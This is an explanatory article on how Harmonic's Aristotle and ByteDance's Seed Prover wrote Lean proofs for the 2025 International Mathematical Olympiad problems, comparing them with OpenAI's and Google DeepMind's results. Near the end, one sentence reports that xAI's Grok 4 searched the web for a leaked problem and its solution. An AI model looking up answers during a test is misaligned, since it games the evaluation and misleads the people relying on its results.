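# Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed Prover at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

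## What Harmonic and ByteDance announced in July 2025

Aristotle and Seed Prover are artificial intelligence systems that write mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. Harmonic, an American start-up that works on mathematical reasoning, built Aristotle, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Seed Prover. In July 2025 both companies ran their systems on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and published the proofs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results on the same problems within the same ten days, with proofs in ordinary prose. All four companies eventually proved Problems 1 to 5, and none proved Problem 6. However, the four results differ considerably in official standing, and ByteDance's fifth proof came too late to count.

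### The contest and its gold cutoff

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts 4.5 hours. A problem is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42. The 2025 contest took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, and the students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

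Contestants write proofs, and markers called coordinators score them. The blogger vEnhance, a coordinator in both years, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Before the exam, the coordinators agree on a marking scheme for each problem that sets the points for each kind of partial progress. The coordinators and the leaders of the national teams then read the scripts and meet to settle each score. Partial credit tends to be small. On the 2024 problem that vEnhance marked, most scripts earned 0, 1 or 7.

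The medal cutoffs depend on how the students do. According to the IMO's *Results* table, the 2025 cutoffs were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, and 72 of the 630 contestants won gold. Gold had not required so many points since 2005; the cutoff was 29 in 2024 and 24 in 2021. The jump was due to the mix of problems. vEnhance found Problems 1 to 5 "surprisingly accessible" and Problem 6 "brutal", and 45 students scored exactly 35, the score for five perfect solutions and nothing on the sixth problem. An AI system with that score would have tied with those 45 students and ranked behind 27 others, and losing one point would have dropped it to silver.

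### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a program writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved, most of which come from a large shared library called Mathlib. Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, ByteDance's paper on its system, illustrate the language with a proof that 1 + 2 = 3. Cut down to three lines, it looks like this:

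```lean
theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by
  have h0 : 1 + 1 = 2 := by ring
  linarith [h0]
```

The first line is the formal statement, the claim that needs a proof. The second line proves a smaller fact, `h0`, with `ring`, a command for algebraic identities. The third line completes the proof with `linarith`, which handles linear equations and inequalities and may use the fact in brackets. Lean could prove this statement in one step, but the example uses two to show how a longer proof is structured. If the 3 is changed to a 4, Lean returns an error. An author can skip a step by writing `sorry` in its place, but Lean then lists the gap among the proof's assumptions, where anyone can find it.

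Mathematicians and IMO contestants normally write natural-language proofs, which a person has to read to check. This can be difficult. *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's paper on the system, describes a prose draft for Problem 4 in which Aristotle used "decreasing" for three different things: sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point. This left a gap in the argument, which the system repaired while turning the draft into Lean.

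This rigour makes proofs longer, because Lean requires justification for steps that any human marker would accept without it. ByteDance's proof of the same problem runs to 4,000 lines. Lean also gives no partial credit, and it checks a proof only against the formal statement, so somebody must first translate the problem correctly. Harmonic and ByteDance both did this by hand. Plane geometry is awkward to express in Lean, and for Problem 2 both companies used a geometry engine, a separate program that derives facts about a figure by fixed rules.

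Google DeepMind had taken much the same approach at the 2024 IMO with AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2. Together they scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold cutoff. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems solved four of the six, one within minutes and the others in up to three days, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

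### Four results in ten days

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Unnamed experimental model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Seed Prover | Aristotle |
| Announced | 19 July | 21 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| Problems solved | 1–5 | 1–5 | 2–5 by the deadline, 1 afterwards | 1–5 |
| Points | 35, on OpenAI's own marking | 35, certified | 30, certified | No score reported |
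| Who marked | Three former IMO medalists, recruited by OpenAI | IMO coordinators | The IMO | No human marker reported; software checked the proofs |
| Time allowed | Two 4.5-hour sessions | The contest's 4.5-hour limit | Until 18 July | No limit stated |
| Form of proof | Natural language | Natural language | Lean, with a geometry engine for Problem 2 | Lean, with a geometry engine for Problem 2 |

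OpenAI was the first to announce its result, through its researcher Alexander Wei on 19 July (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The forum thread *openai claims imo gold medal* reproduces his announcement at length. Three former IMO medalists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Wei described the model as general-purpose and said it had worked without tools or internet access.

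The IMO played no part in that marking. Three weeks earlier, Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, had pointed out on the Lean community's chat site that the IMO does not publish its marking schemes, so a company that wanted a score comparable with the students' needed to arrange for coordinators to mark its scripts (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). This probably matters less than it might in OpenAI's case, because a complete and correct proof earns 7 under any sensible scheme. The official scheme would make a difference only if one of the five proofs had a gap, but with the cutoff at 35, one gap would have been enough to lose the gold.

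Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, explained why the company was outside the official arrangements. In a statement Willison quotes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Brown says the IMO emailed about two months beforehand to offer OpenAI a place in a formal version of the contest that used Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown says nobody offered it a natural-language option.

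DeepMind followed on 21 July. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that IMO coordinators marked the model's solutions by the same criteria as the students' and gave them 35 points. The post includes a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. Davies (2025) also reports for Euronews that the IMO confirmed DeepMind's result, and that OpenAI had not entered. Neither company's model made any progress on Problem 6, on which, by Willison's count, only six of the 630 students earned full marks.

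### What the IMO asked about timing

The companies give different accounts of when they were free to publish. Harmonic posted on 20 July that the IMO Board had asked it, "along with the other leading AI companies that participated", to hold its results until 28 July (quoted in Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the Board had originally asked for results to be held until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their due recognition. He added that DeepMind was then given permission to publish. Brown says that a board member asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, that OpenAI did so, and that nobody made any further request.

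These accounts are compatible if the Board made its fuller request only to the companies it was working with. But accounts of when OpenAI posted relative to the closing ceremony do conflict. Edwards reports that an IMO coordinator accused OpenAI of posting before the ceremony. A volunteer grader, writing in *IMO 2025* (2025) without naming the company, puts the first announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals, which is closer to what Brown described. The grader was still unhappy. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

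According to Edwards, OpenAI's post prompted DeepMind to bring its announcement forward. ByteDance published two days after DeepMind, and Harmonic kept to its planned date of 28 July.

### What certification covers

The same grader objected to the phrase "officially graded". The grader argued that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is not the same as having work marked through channels that all the officials endorse, so a company that claims official grading on that basis is misrepresenting it "at best". Dolinar's public statement weakens this complaint, at least for DeepMind, because the organisation's president would be unlikely to confirm a score that the organisation disowned. The grader may still be right that few people did the marking.

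The certificate's limits are clearer. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed the submitted answers as complete and correct but did not validate the system or the process behind them. Dolinar said more bluntly, in a statement quoted by Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used and whether any human helped. The company's word is therefore the only evidence of how its answers were produced.

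### ByteDance's 30 points

ByteDance took part by official invitation. On 23 July, ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research group, reported that the IMO had certified a score of 30 points, enough for a silver medal, with marks of 2/7/7/7/7/0 on the six problems. The group says it confirmed the score with the IMO Committee before publication. The announcement does not quote an IMO official, so the evidence for certification is weaker than for DeepMind's score, but ByteDance would probably have claimed a higher score if it had made one up.

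The 2 points on Problem 1 are partial credit. That problem asks how many lines of a certain kind can appear when *n* lines cover a triangular grid of dots. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever the size of the grid. A full solution must give arrangements with those numbers and prove that no other number can occur. By the deadline Seed Prover had the right construction but no proof. In Lean the theorem would have remained unproved, so only a human marking scheme could award these points.

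The system kept searching after the contest and completed a proof of Problem 1 four days later. That proof accounts for the figure of five out of six, which can easily mislead readers of the paper. *Seed-Prover* states in its abstract that ByteDance used its systems "to participate in IMO 2025" and fully proved five of the six problems, but the abstract doesn't mention the deadline. The results table lists 4/6 for the contest and 5/6 "post-competition", and the text gives the IMO's submission deadline as 18 July and places the proof of Problem 1 after it. Harmonic's own researchers seem to have used the larger number, since in *Aristotle* they credit ByteDance with "a gold-medal IMO 2025 score". ByteDance had a silver-medal score, which the fifth proof would have raised to 35 if the system had finished it in time.

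### Harmonic's five proofs

Harmonic announced its result in a livestream on 28 July and put the proofs on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It described the result as "Gold Medal-level performance" in its announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, and as "gold-medal-equivalent" in the later paper. Both phrases rest on Harmonic's own scoring of five complete proofs at 7 points each, for a total of 35. Neither the announcement nor the paper reports a score from IMO markers.

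Harmonic took part in the IMO only in a loose sense: it was in touch with the organisers and respected their embargo, but its result has no certified score. In its post of 20 July, Harmonic counts itself among the companies that participated, and the Board evidently dealt with it over timing. But when members of the Lean community asked why Harmonic had written its own formal statements, its chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied that there had been no official AI competition and hence no official Lean statements (Meiburg, Myers, Asher and others, 2025, *Harmonic*). Myers agreed that the IMO had not run a contest between AIs, but believed that it had been ready to supply Lean versions of the problems to any company that wanted them. The chief coordinator had asked Myers about providing them a few days before it emerged that all the companies wanted the problems in English.

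Harmonic would answer that the proofs need no marker, since it said in its announcement that they "critically did not require human checking". That is nearly true, but participants in the same thread noticed that the proofs of Problems 3 and 4 use a command called `native_decide`, which has the computer run a calculation and accepts the result without the usual step-by-step check. Lean records this as an extra assumption. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, went through these uses by hand and found them correct. Myers thought that a proof needing such a review counts as an informal solution, however good it is. Achim replied that Aristotle could run without the command with little loss in performance.

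These calculations are tiny. Alex Meiburg, who posted the figures for Harmonic, counted one in the proof of Problem 3, where the computer confirms that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. Nobody in the thread suggested that any proof was wrong.

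## How the two systems found their proofs

Lean checks proofs, but whoever writes the code has to do most of the work of finding them. Both companies used a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, to generate candidate proofs until Lean accepted one. A full IMO proof in Lean is usually too long to get right in one attempt, so Aristotle and Seed Prover both divide a problem into lemmas, smaller results that the main proof can use. They differ mainly in where the lemmas come from and how much code the model writes before Lean checks it.

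The four problems the companies solved in Lean require an answer as well as a proof, and the formal statement has to include that answer. In Problem 3, for example, the answer is the constant 4. Both companies had a language model propose the answers before people wrote the formal statements. Harmonic's Tudor Achim told Meiburg and colleagues that a separate system proposed the answers for Aristotle, and that the prover received the final answer without the reasoning behind it.

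### Aristotle's drafts and lemmas

From the formal statement onwards, Aristotle works through a loop, which *Aristotle* sets out as follows:

1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary prose.
2. The model rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas that build on each other, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean, without their proofs.
4. Lean reports any errors in these statements, and the model corrects them.
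5. A search program tries to prove the lemmas, and then the theorem with the help of the lemmas it has proved.

This process is unreliable at every stage. The prose proof typically has gaps, and some lemmas change meaning in translation. However, Harmonic found that enough lemmas were correct and useful for the loop to do better than the search program alone.

If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and returns the list to the model. It prompts the model to consider whether the strategy is wrong, or is right but has steps too large for the search. The model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones, and the search starts again. For the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this loop in parallel so that they could pursue different drafts, and took individual copies through several rounds of revision.

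### How the search works

The search builds a proof one step at a time. A step is a short piece of Lean code, often a single command, that either proves the current goal or replaces it with new goals.

Suppose the goal is to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. One step splits the problem into two cases, *n* even and *n* odd, which leaves two goals. Another rewrites *n*² + *n* as *n*(*n* + 1), which leaves one goal. Only one of these steps has to work, so the choice between steps is an OR. But the split into cases works only if the search proves both goals, so the goals within a step form an AND.

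A language model with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) proposes the steps. It receives the current goal, the steps that led there and the prose proof, if there is one. It reasons in text before writing each step, and adds comments to the code, which it can still see later in the proof. It also estimates how likely the search is to prove each goal. Harmonic combines these estimates using a method derived from the one that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, used to choose its moves. If two routes lead to the same goal, the search merges them to avoid repeating work.

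The AND/OR structure determines where the search focuses. The search favours the most promising step for each goal, because only one step has to work. Among the goals that a step creates, it tries the hardest first, because the step fails if any of them can't be proved. If a step creates nine easy goals and one impossible one, proving the easy ones first would waste time.

The search can also try to disprove each goal by proving its negation. This is useful because the lemmas come from error-prone drafts, so some may be false. If it succeeds, the search can abandon the goal and any step that depends on it. Harmonic also tried this on a few chapters of an analysis textbook by Terence Tao, where Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples.

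When the search finishes, Aristotle writes the proof as a single Lean file and has Lean recheck it from the start, including which assumptions it uses.

### Training before and during the run

Harmonic started with an existing language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by trial and error. The search looked for proofs of a large collection of statements. The model trained on the less trivial proofs the search found, and the improved model guided further searches. To learn which goals are promising, the model also trained on disproved goals near those proofs and on nearby goals that the search had failed to prove after a serious effort. The collection of statements was too large for people to translate into Lean, so Harmonic built a system to translate it automatically.

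Aristotle continued to train its model while working on the IMO problems. If a batch of attempts on a problem and its lemmas left the problem unsolved, Aristotle retrained the model on those attempts and tried again. Before the contest, Harmonic had found that this retraining solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of searching. Lemmas from different drafts often need similar arguments, so retraining can also help the model use a technique from one draft in another. According to Harmonic, retraining sped up the work on lemmas during the contest.

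The total running time is unknown. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked Meiburg and colleagues how long Aristotle and the system that proposed the answers had each taken, but nobody in the thread replied. There is also no figure for total computing power, so Harmonic's result can't support any claim about efficiency.

Aristotle's finished proofs are long, and those of Problems 1 and 5 run to 96,000 and 98,000 characters. In the same thread, Justin Asher compared them with a collection of earlier IMO solutions in Lean, the longest of which had 47,000. Joseph Myers, who had written the two longest solutions in that collection, pointed out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI. Reviewers had helped shorten the collection's proofs, and Myers had moved the generally useful lemmas into Mathlib, whereas Aristotle had to prove anything missing from Mathlib within its own solution.

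### Repairing the proof of Problem 4

Problem 4 concerns an infinite sequence of positive integers, each with at least three proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself). Every term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. The task is to find all possible first terms. A sequence can start with 6, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so every term is 6. It can't start with 15, because the next term would be 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, which has only two proper divisors.

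One way to rule out a starting value is to show that the sequence would have to fall forever, which is impossible for positive integers. Aristotle's prose draft contains a flawed argument of this kind. It concludes that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" once one term is smaller than the term before, but one fall doesn't guarantee another. It then adds that this could happen only if the sequence eventually became constant, which a strictly decreasing sequence never does.

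In prose, the word "decreasing" can hide the difference. In Lean, the three meanings that the draft confused are three separate statements:

```lean
∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n    -- the sequence falls at every step
∀ n, a (n + 1) ≤ a n    -- the sequence never rises
∃ n, a (n + 1) < a n    -- the sequence falls at some step
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some". Lean will not accept a proof of the third statement where an argument needs the first, so a proof has to show that the sequence keeps falling. This is easy if a term is odd. All of its divisors are odd, and the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so the next term is odd too. The three largest proper divisors are at most a third, a fifth and a seventh of the term, so their sum is less than the term. The sequence therefore falls at this step and at every later one. Even numbers that aren't multiples of 3 need a longer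 argument of the same type.

Harmonic reports that Aristotle kept the main ideas of the draft and filled in the missing logic. The comments in the final code give a corrected version of the argument in prose. This repair was probably easier than many. *Aristotle* notes that there is essentially only one argument for Problem 4, and the draft already had it. A draft with the wrong strategy would have needed replacing. Harmonic also chose the example, so it does not show how often such repairs succeed.

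Working in Lean may also affect which proofs Aristotle finds. A typical human solution to Problem 1 uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle found a more algebraic argument based on permutations that move every element. Harmonic describes this argument as unlike most human proofs it saw.

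### Seed Prover's three settings

Seed Prover writes a whole proof, gives it to Lean, and uses the error messages to write a better one. ByteDance trained its model to begin with lemmas and put the main theorem at the end. In this style, the earlier proof that 1 + 2 = 3 becomes:

```lean
lemma h0 : 1 + 1 = 2 := by ring
theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by linarith [h0]
```

Lean can check a lemma separately from the theorem. If the proof of the theorem fails, the system can still use the lemma in the next attempt or combine it with lemmas from other attempts.

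ByteDance also trained its model with reinforcement learning. According to *Seed-Prover*, the model earned a reward of 1 for proving a statement and 0 for failing, with a penalty if it didn't write lemmas first. ByteDance left out statements that the model already proved more than a quarter of the time. Some prompts included failed attempts, error messages or lemmas that Lean had already accepted, so the model practiced repairing proofs as well as writing them from scratch.

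ByteDance can choose among three settings for each problem. The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts and allows 8 to 16 repairs of each, which takes an hour or two. Some repairs only fix the syntax, while others change the whole approach. Repair takes much less computation than starting again. With the light setting, which allows the equivalent of 64 to 256 complete proofs, Seed Prover solved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO. Without repair, solving the same problem required allowing 8,192 attempts.

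The medium setting adds a second loop inside the first. When an attempt contains a lemma that the system can't prove, the system starts a separate run for that lemma, with 8 attempts and 8 repairs per attempt. If the run proves the lemma, the system adds it to the prompt for the main problem. The medium setting can take days and produce proofs of more than 1,000 lines.

Both of these settings depend on the model producing a reasonable approach to the problem. The heavy setting is for problems where it doesn't. It begins with about 5,000 conjectures, which are guesses at facts that might be true and useful. For a problem about an unknown function, a conjecture might be that the function always increases, or that it never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each conjecture with the light setting. It adds the proved ones to a pool of lemmas and uses them to generate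 new conjectures. After some days the pool holds several thousand facts. The system ranks them, favoring those that were hard to prove, and gives the top few hundred to a medium run on the main problem.

This is the largest difference from Aristotle, whose lemmas come from a draft of a complete proof. Seed Prover can accumulate facts about a problem before it is clear which will be useful, and ByteDance argues that this lets it solve problems that its model can't solve in prose. The approach takes a great deal of computation. Even at the low end of the light setting's budget, the system can generate up to 320,000 proofs for 5,000 conjectures before the medium run begins.

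ByteDance ran the medium and heavy settings side by side on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. The times and lengths below come from ByteDance Seed, and the settings come from *Seed-Prover*.

| Problem | Subject | What solved it | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | Heavy setting | Four further days after the contest | 4,000 lines |
| 2 | Geometry | Geometry engine | 2 seconds | Not in Lean |
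| 3 | Number theory | Heavy setting | Three days | 2,000 lines |
| 4 | Number theory | Heavy setting | Three days | 4,000 lines |
| 5 | Combinatorics and algebra | Medium setting | Within one day | Not reported |

Problem 1 took the longest to prove, although the first problem of an IMO paper is normally meant to be the easiest. A likely reason is that it is a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On a set of 155 past IMO problems, Seed Prover proved 72 of the 85 in algebra and 42 of the 55 in number theory, but only 7 of the 14 in combinatorics. Problem 6, which neither system solved, is also a combinatorics problem.

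### The geometry engines

For Problem 2, both companies used geometry engines that followed the approach of DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Such an engine derives facts until it reaches the conclusion it is trying to prove or can't derive any more. If it gets stuck, the figure may need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention.

ByteDance's engine, Seed-Geometry, uses a language model to suggest these additions. To train the model, ByteDance generated over 230 million geometry problems that require them. The system solved 43 of the geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024, one more than AlphaGeometry 2. It solved Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO in two seconds, after a person had translated the problem into the engine's own language.

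Harmonic built its geometry solver around an engine called Yuclid and released the engine's code. Yuclid first uses a numerical drawing of the figure to find the rules that might apply, so it doesn't have to try the rest. It handles relations between angles and lengths by solving systems of linear equations. On a standard set of 30 olympiad problems, it solves 17 in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core, without adding any points to the figures.

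### Seed Prover 1.5

ByteDance announced a successor to Seed Prover in December 2025. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du et al., 2025) argues that systems call Lean too often when they build proofs step by step and too rarely when they write whole proofs at once. The new prover submits one lemma at a time and stores those that Lean accepts. Between submissions, it can search Mathlib for useful theorems or run short programs to check a calculation.

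The rest of the system is closer to Aristotle than to the first Seed Prover. One model writes a proof in prose. A second turns it into a Lean sketch, which states the lemmas but has `sorry` in place of their proofs. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the second model revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system treats the lemma as a new problem, with its own prose proof and sketch.

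Harmonic had already described the features that Aristotle shared with the first Seed Prover as "convergent evolution", and took them as evidence that breaking problems down in prose and training on Lean's feedback are both crucial. ByteDance's redesign supports this view but doesn't show how much each part contributes. Results on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from an undergraduate contest, give some indication. The first Seed Prover proved 331 on its medium setting, using 18 days of a graphics chip's time per problem. The new prover on its own proved 359, and *Seed Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports that it used about 0.4 chip-days per problem. The better model therefore explains most of the reduction in computation. Adding the prose proofs and sketches raised the total to 580, but the full system used about 25 times as much computation as the prover alone.

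Seed Prover 1.5 proved the same five 2025 IMO problems as its predecessor. It took 1 hour on Problem 5, 5 hours on Problem 3, 8 hours on Problem 4 and 16.5 hours on Problem 1, while Seed-Geometry again solved Problem 2 in well under a minute. ByteDance's headline figure of 16.5 hours is the time for the slowest problem, and the five times add up to about 30 hours. The computing budget was about 20 chip-days per problem, close to that of the old medium setting.

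Myers discussed the figures in a reply to Zheng (2025) in the Lean community chat thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. Myers noted that three of the five problems each took longer than the 4.5 hours students have for a whole exam paper. Myers also took the time for Problem 1 as a sign that some combinatorics is especially hard in Lean, at least for AI. Zheng Yuan, one of the ByteDance researchers, replied that good training data for combinatorics is hard to create, and thought Mathlib also lacked some of the necessary tools.

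This run came five months after the IMO problems became public, so it can't count as a contest result. Solutions were widely available by then, including Lean proofs from both companies. *Seed-Prover 1.5* says these could not have reached the training data, but outsiders can't check that. Even if it is right, ByteDance knew which problems the first version had struggled with when it designed the second. The 2025 Putnam, the contest behind PutnamBench, is a better test because students took it only about two weeks before ByteDance published. Seed Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems within 9 hours, using up to 40 chip-days per problem.

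## How to judge a formal result against a gold medal

A student who wins gold at the IMO reads the official problems, has nine hours over two days to solve them, and writes proofs for coordinators to mark. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept fairly close to these conditions. Harmonic and ByteDance did not, because people rewrote the problems for their systems, a language model supplied the answers before the proving began, and Seed Prover ran for days. However, their systems wrote proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. A fair comparison with a gold medal depends on how much each departure helped the systems and how much of the work Lean checked.

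### Translating the problems

A valid Lean proof is worthless if the formal statement is wrong. Problem 3 illustrates the risk. A function *f* from the positive integers to the positive integers is "bonza" if *f*(*a*) divides `b^a - f(b)^f(a)` for all positive integers *a* and *b*. The task is to find the smallest constant *c* such that every bonza function satisfies *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every *n*. The answer is 4. Here is a possible Lean version, without the definition of `Bonza`:

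```lean
theorem problem3 :
    IsLeast {c : ℝ | ∀ f, Bonza f → ∀ n, f n ≤ c * n} 4 := by
  sorry
```

`IsLeast` asks for a proof that 4 works and that no smaller number does.

Suppose the translator wrote the definition of `Bonza` with Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero and 1 − 5 is 0. Then *f*(*n*) = 5*n* would count as bonza, because `(5b)^(5a)` is never smaller than `b^a`, so the difference would always be 0, which every positive integer divides. The same goes for 6*n*, 7*n* and so on, so no constant would work and the theorem would be false. Someone would probably notice this mistake, because no system could prove the theorem. Mistakes that make a problem easier are more dangerous. If the translator asked only for a proof that *f*(*n*) ≤ 4*n*, Lean would accept a solution that doesn't show that 4 is the smallest constant that works.

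Anyone can check the published Lean files for such mistakes. None of the Lean users who examined Harmonic's files reported a translation that changed a problem. But Bhavik Mehta told Meiburg and colleagues that the theorems in Harmonic's statement files did not match those in its solution files, so a reader has to check the version in the solution file, above the proof.

A correct formal statement can still make a problem easier. Myers (2025) released neutral Lean versions of the problems on 16 July in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, and Ralph Furman replied that the choice of wording might matter for Problem 1. A formal statement of that problem can place the lines and points in the real plane, as Myers's does, or describe them with whole numbers. Myers wrote that companies reporting Lean results without a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". Harmonic and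 ByteDance each wrote their own versions. This makes the two systems harder to compare, but it probably gave neither much of an advantage over the students, since a faithful translation contains no ideas for the proof.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models read the problems in ordinary language, so their results don't depend on a translation.

### Finding the answers

A student has to discover the 4 in the theorem above. All five non-geometry problems from 2025 require an answer of this kind, and Myers's versions leave one blank for the answer and another for the proof. Lean users sometimes call this format "hard mode". When Harmonic presented its proofs, Myers asked whether Aristotle had received the problems "in easy mode, with the answer included".

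Aristotle's prover had been given the answers, but not by a person. A language model with basic mathematical programming tools proposed them, according to *Aristotle*, and ByteDance used its Seed1.6-Thinking model for this step. AlphaProof had also started from candidate answers in 2024. Jason Rute recalled in Myers's thread that Google DeepMind took them from its Gemini model, and that AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, which quickly eliminated the bad ones. Neither *Aristotle* nor *Seed-Prover* explains how the company narrowed several candidates to the one in the theorem. If a person chose it, that person may have done a little of the system's work.

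*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that it would be "cheating" if the prompt for Problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere. The Lean statement of Problem 4 has to contain the entire answer, which is a good reason not to credit the prover alone with solving the problem. It is a weaker objection to the company's whole system, in which a model also found the answer.

Knowing the answer helps more with some problems than others, and it helps very little with Problem 3. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) outlines a version of the standard solution by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Apart from *f*(*n*) = *n*, every bonza function equals 1 at each odd prime, and all its values are powers of 2. Setting *a* = *n* and *b* = 3 in the definition then shows that *f*(*n*) divides `3^n - 1`. The largest power of 2 that divides this number is 2 if *n* is odd, and 4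 times the largest power of 2 that divides *n* if *n* is even. For example, when *n* = 4, `3^4 - 1` is 80, which is 16 × 5. Either way, *f*(*n*) can't exceed 4*n*. A solver who gets this far has found the 4 without a hint, and only needs an example to show that a smaller constant fails.

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover all but exactly one square in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. The obvious guess, 4,048, is wrong, and Epoch AI infers from the scores that no language model found the right number in 2025. The Lean statement of the problem that Harmonic's Tudor Achim posted afterwards has the placeholder `sorry` where the answer should be. Harmonic's system may have failed to find the answer, before it used Lean.

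### Gaps and added assumptions

If the statement is correct, Lean can check the proof, but someone has to run it on the right files. Mehta noticed that the standard command for building Harmonic's project did not check the solutions, because the main file didn't include them. Martin Dvořák compiled everything without trouble.

A second command, `#print axioms`, lists the assumptions behind a proof. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard ones. Both `sorry` and `native_decide`, which Aristotle used in its proofs of Problems 3 and 4, add to the list. Niels Voss argued in the same thread that readers should treat the two alike if they have reason to distrust the author, because `native_decide` requires trusting a large amount of compiler code. Voss would still accept a proof if a negligible edit removed `native_decide`.

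Such an edit is easy for some of Harmonic's uses. One of the four in its first proof of Problem 4 checks that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements, which an ordinary command can also do. The other three need a longer proof because they involve sorting, which Lean defines in a way that its core checker can't calculate directly. Two of the calculations also cause runtime errors and rely on the default values that Lean then supplies. Kim Morrison had found the calculations correct but called this "not reassuring".

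Later formal results have come with better checks. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the start-up Axiom Math used a program called SafeVerify to check the Lean proofs its AxiomProver system wrote for the 2025 Putnam. SafeVerify compares a finished proof with a reference statement and rejects extra assumptions, so it would have caught both the mismatched files and `native_decide`.

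### Geometry outside Lean

In its July announcement, Harmonic claimed that Lean verifies every solution Aristotle generates "down to foundational axioms". This seems to conflict with its own accounts of Problem 2. *Aristotle* describes a geometry solver that works "outside of Lean", and Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* credits Yuclid and its companion geometry program, Newclid, with solving Problem 2. But the paper's reference list describes Harmonic's GitHub files as containing Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1 to 5. Unless Harmonic also converted the geometry proof to Lean, which neither account mentions, the claim holds for only four of the five problems.

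ByteDance was clearer about the difference. It linked to Lean files for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 and to a PDF for Problem 2.

Geometry engines still check each deduction against fixed rules, which is stricter than most prose. But Myers counts their proofs as informal, because the engines use their own language and may take facts about the arrangement of points from a diagram. An error in the rules, or a diagram that misses a case, could let a false step through. If we also accept Myers's view of `native_decide`, only Aristotle's proofs of Problems 1 and 5 have Lean's full guarantee. For Problem 2, ByteDance has the better evidence, because the IMO certified full marks for its proof and no outside marker has reported a score for Harmonic's.

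This weakness may not last. AxiomProver used no geometry engine at the Putnam, where one problem involved the centres of circles through three points.

### Time and computing power

Two of the four proofs that Seed Prover finished by the deadline took three days each, far longer than the students had. Aristotle's running time is unknown, and neither Harmonic's announcement nor its paper gives dates for the proofs. Harmonic's 20 July post about holding back results suggests it had some results by then, but outsiders can't tell whether all five proofs met the deadline.

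The date matters because solutions spread quickly. Furman rushed to test public models once the problems leaked, and saw xAI's Grok 4 search the web for the problem and its solution. Nothing suggests that Aristotle did the same, but a dated record would help rule it out.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a much better claim to exam conditions because their models kept to the students' time limit, but a time limit doesn't restrict the number of computers used. In Scientific American, the mathematician Emily Riehl points out that AI systems often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which she compares to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google DeepMind had also given its model a selection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. Students also study old solutions,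 but they can't take them into the exam.

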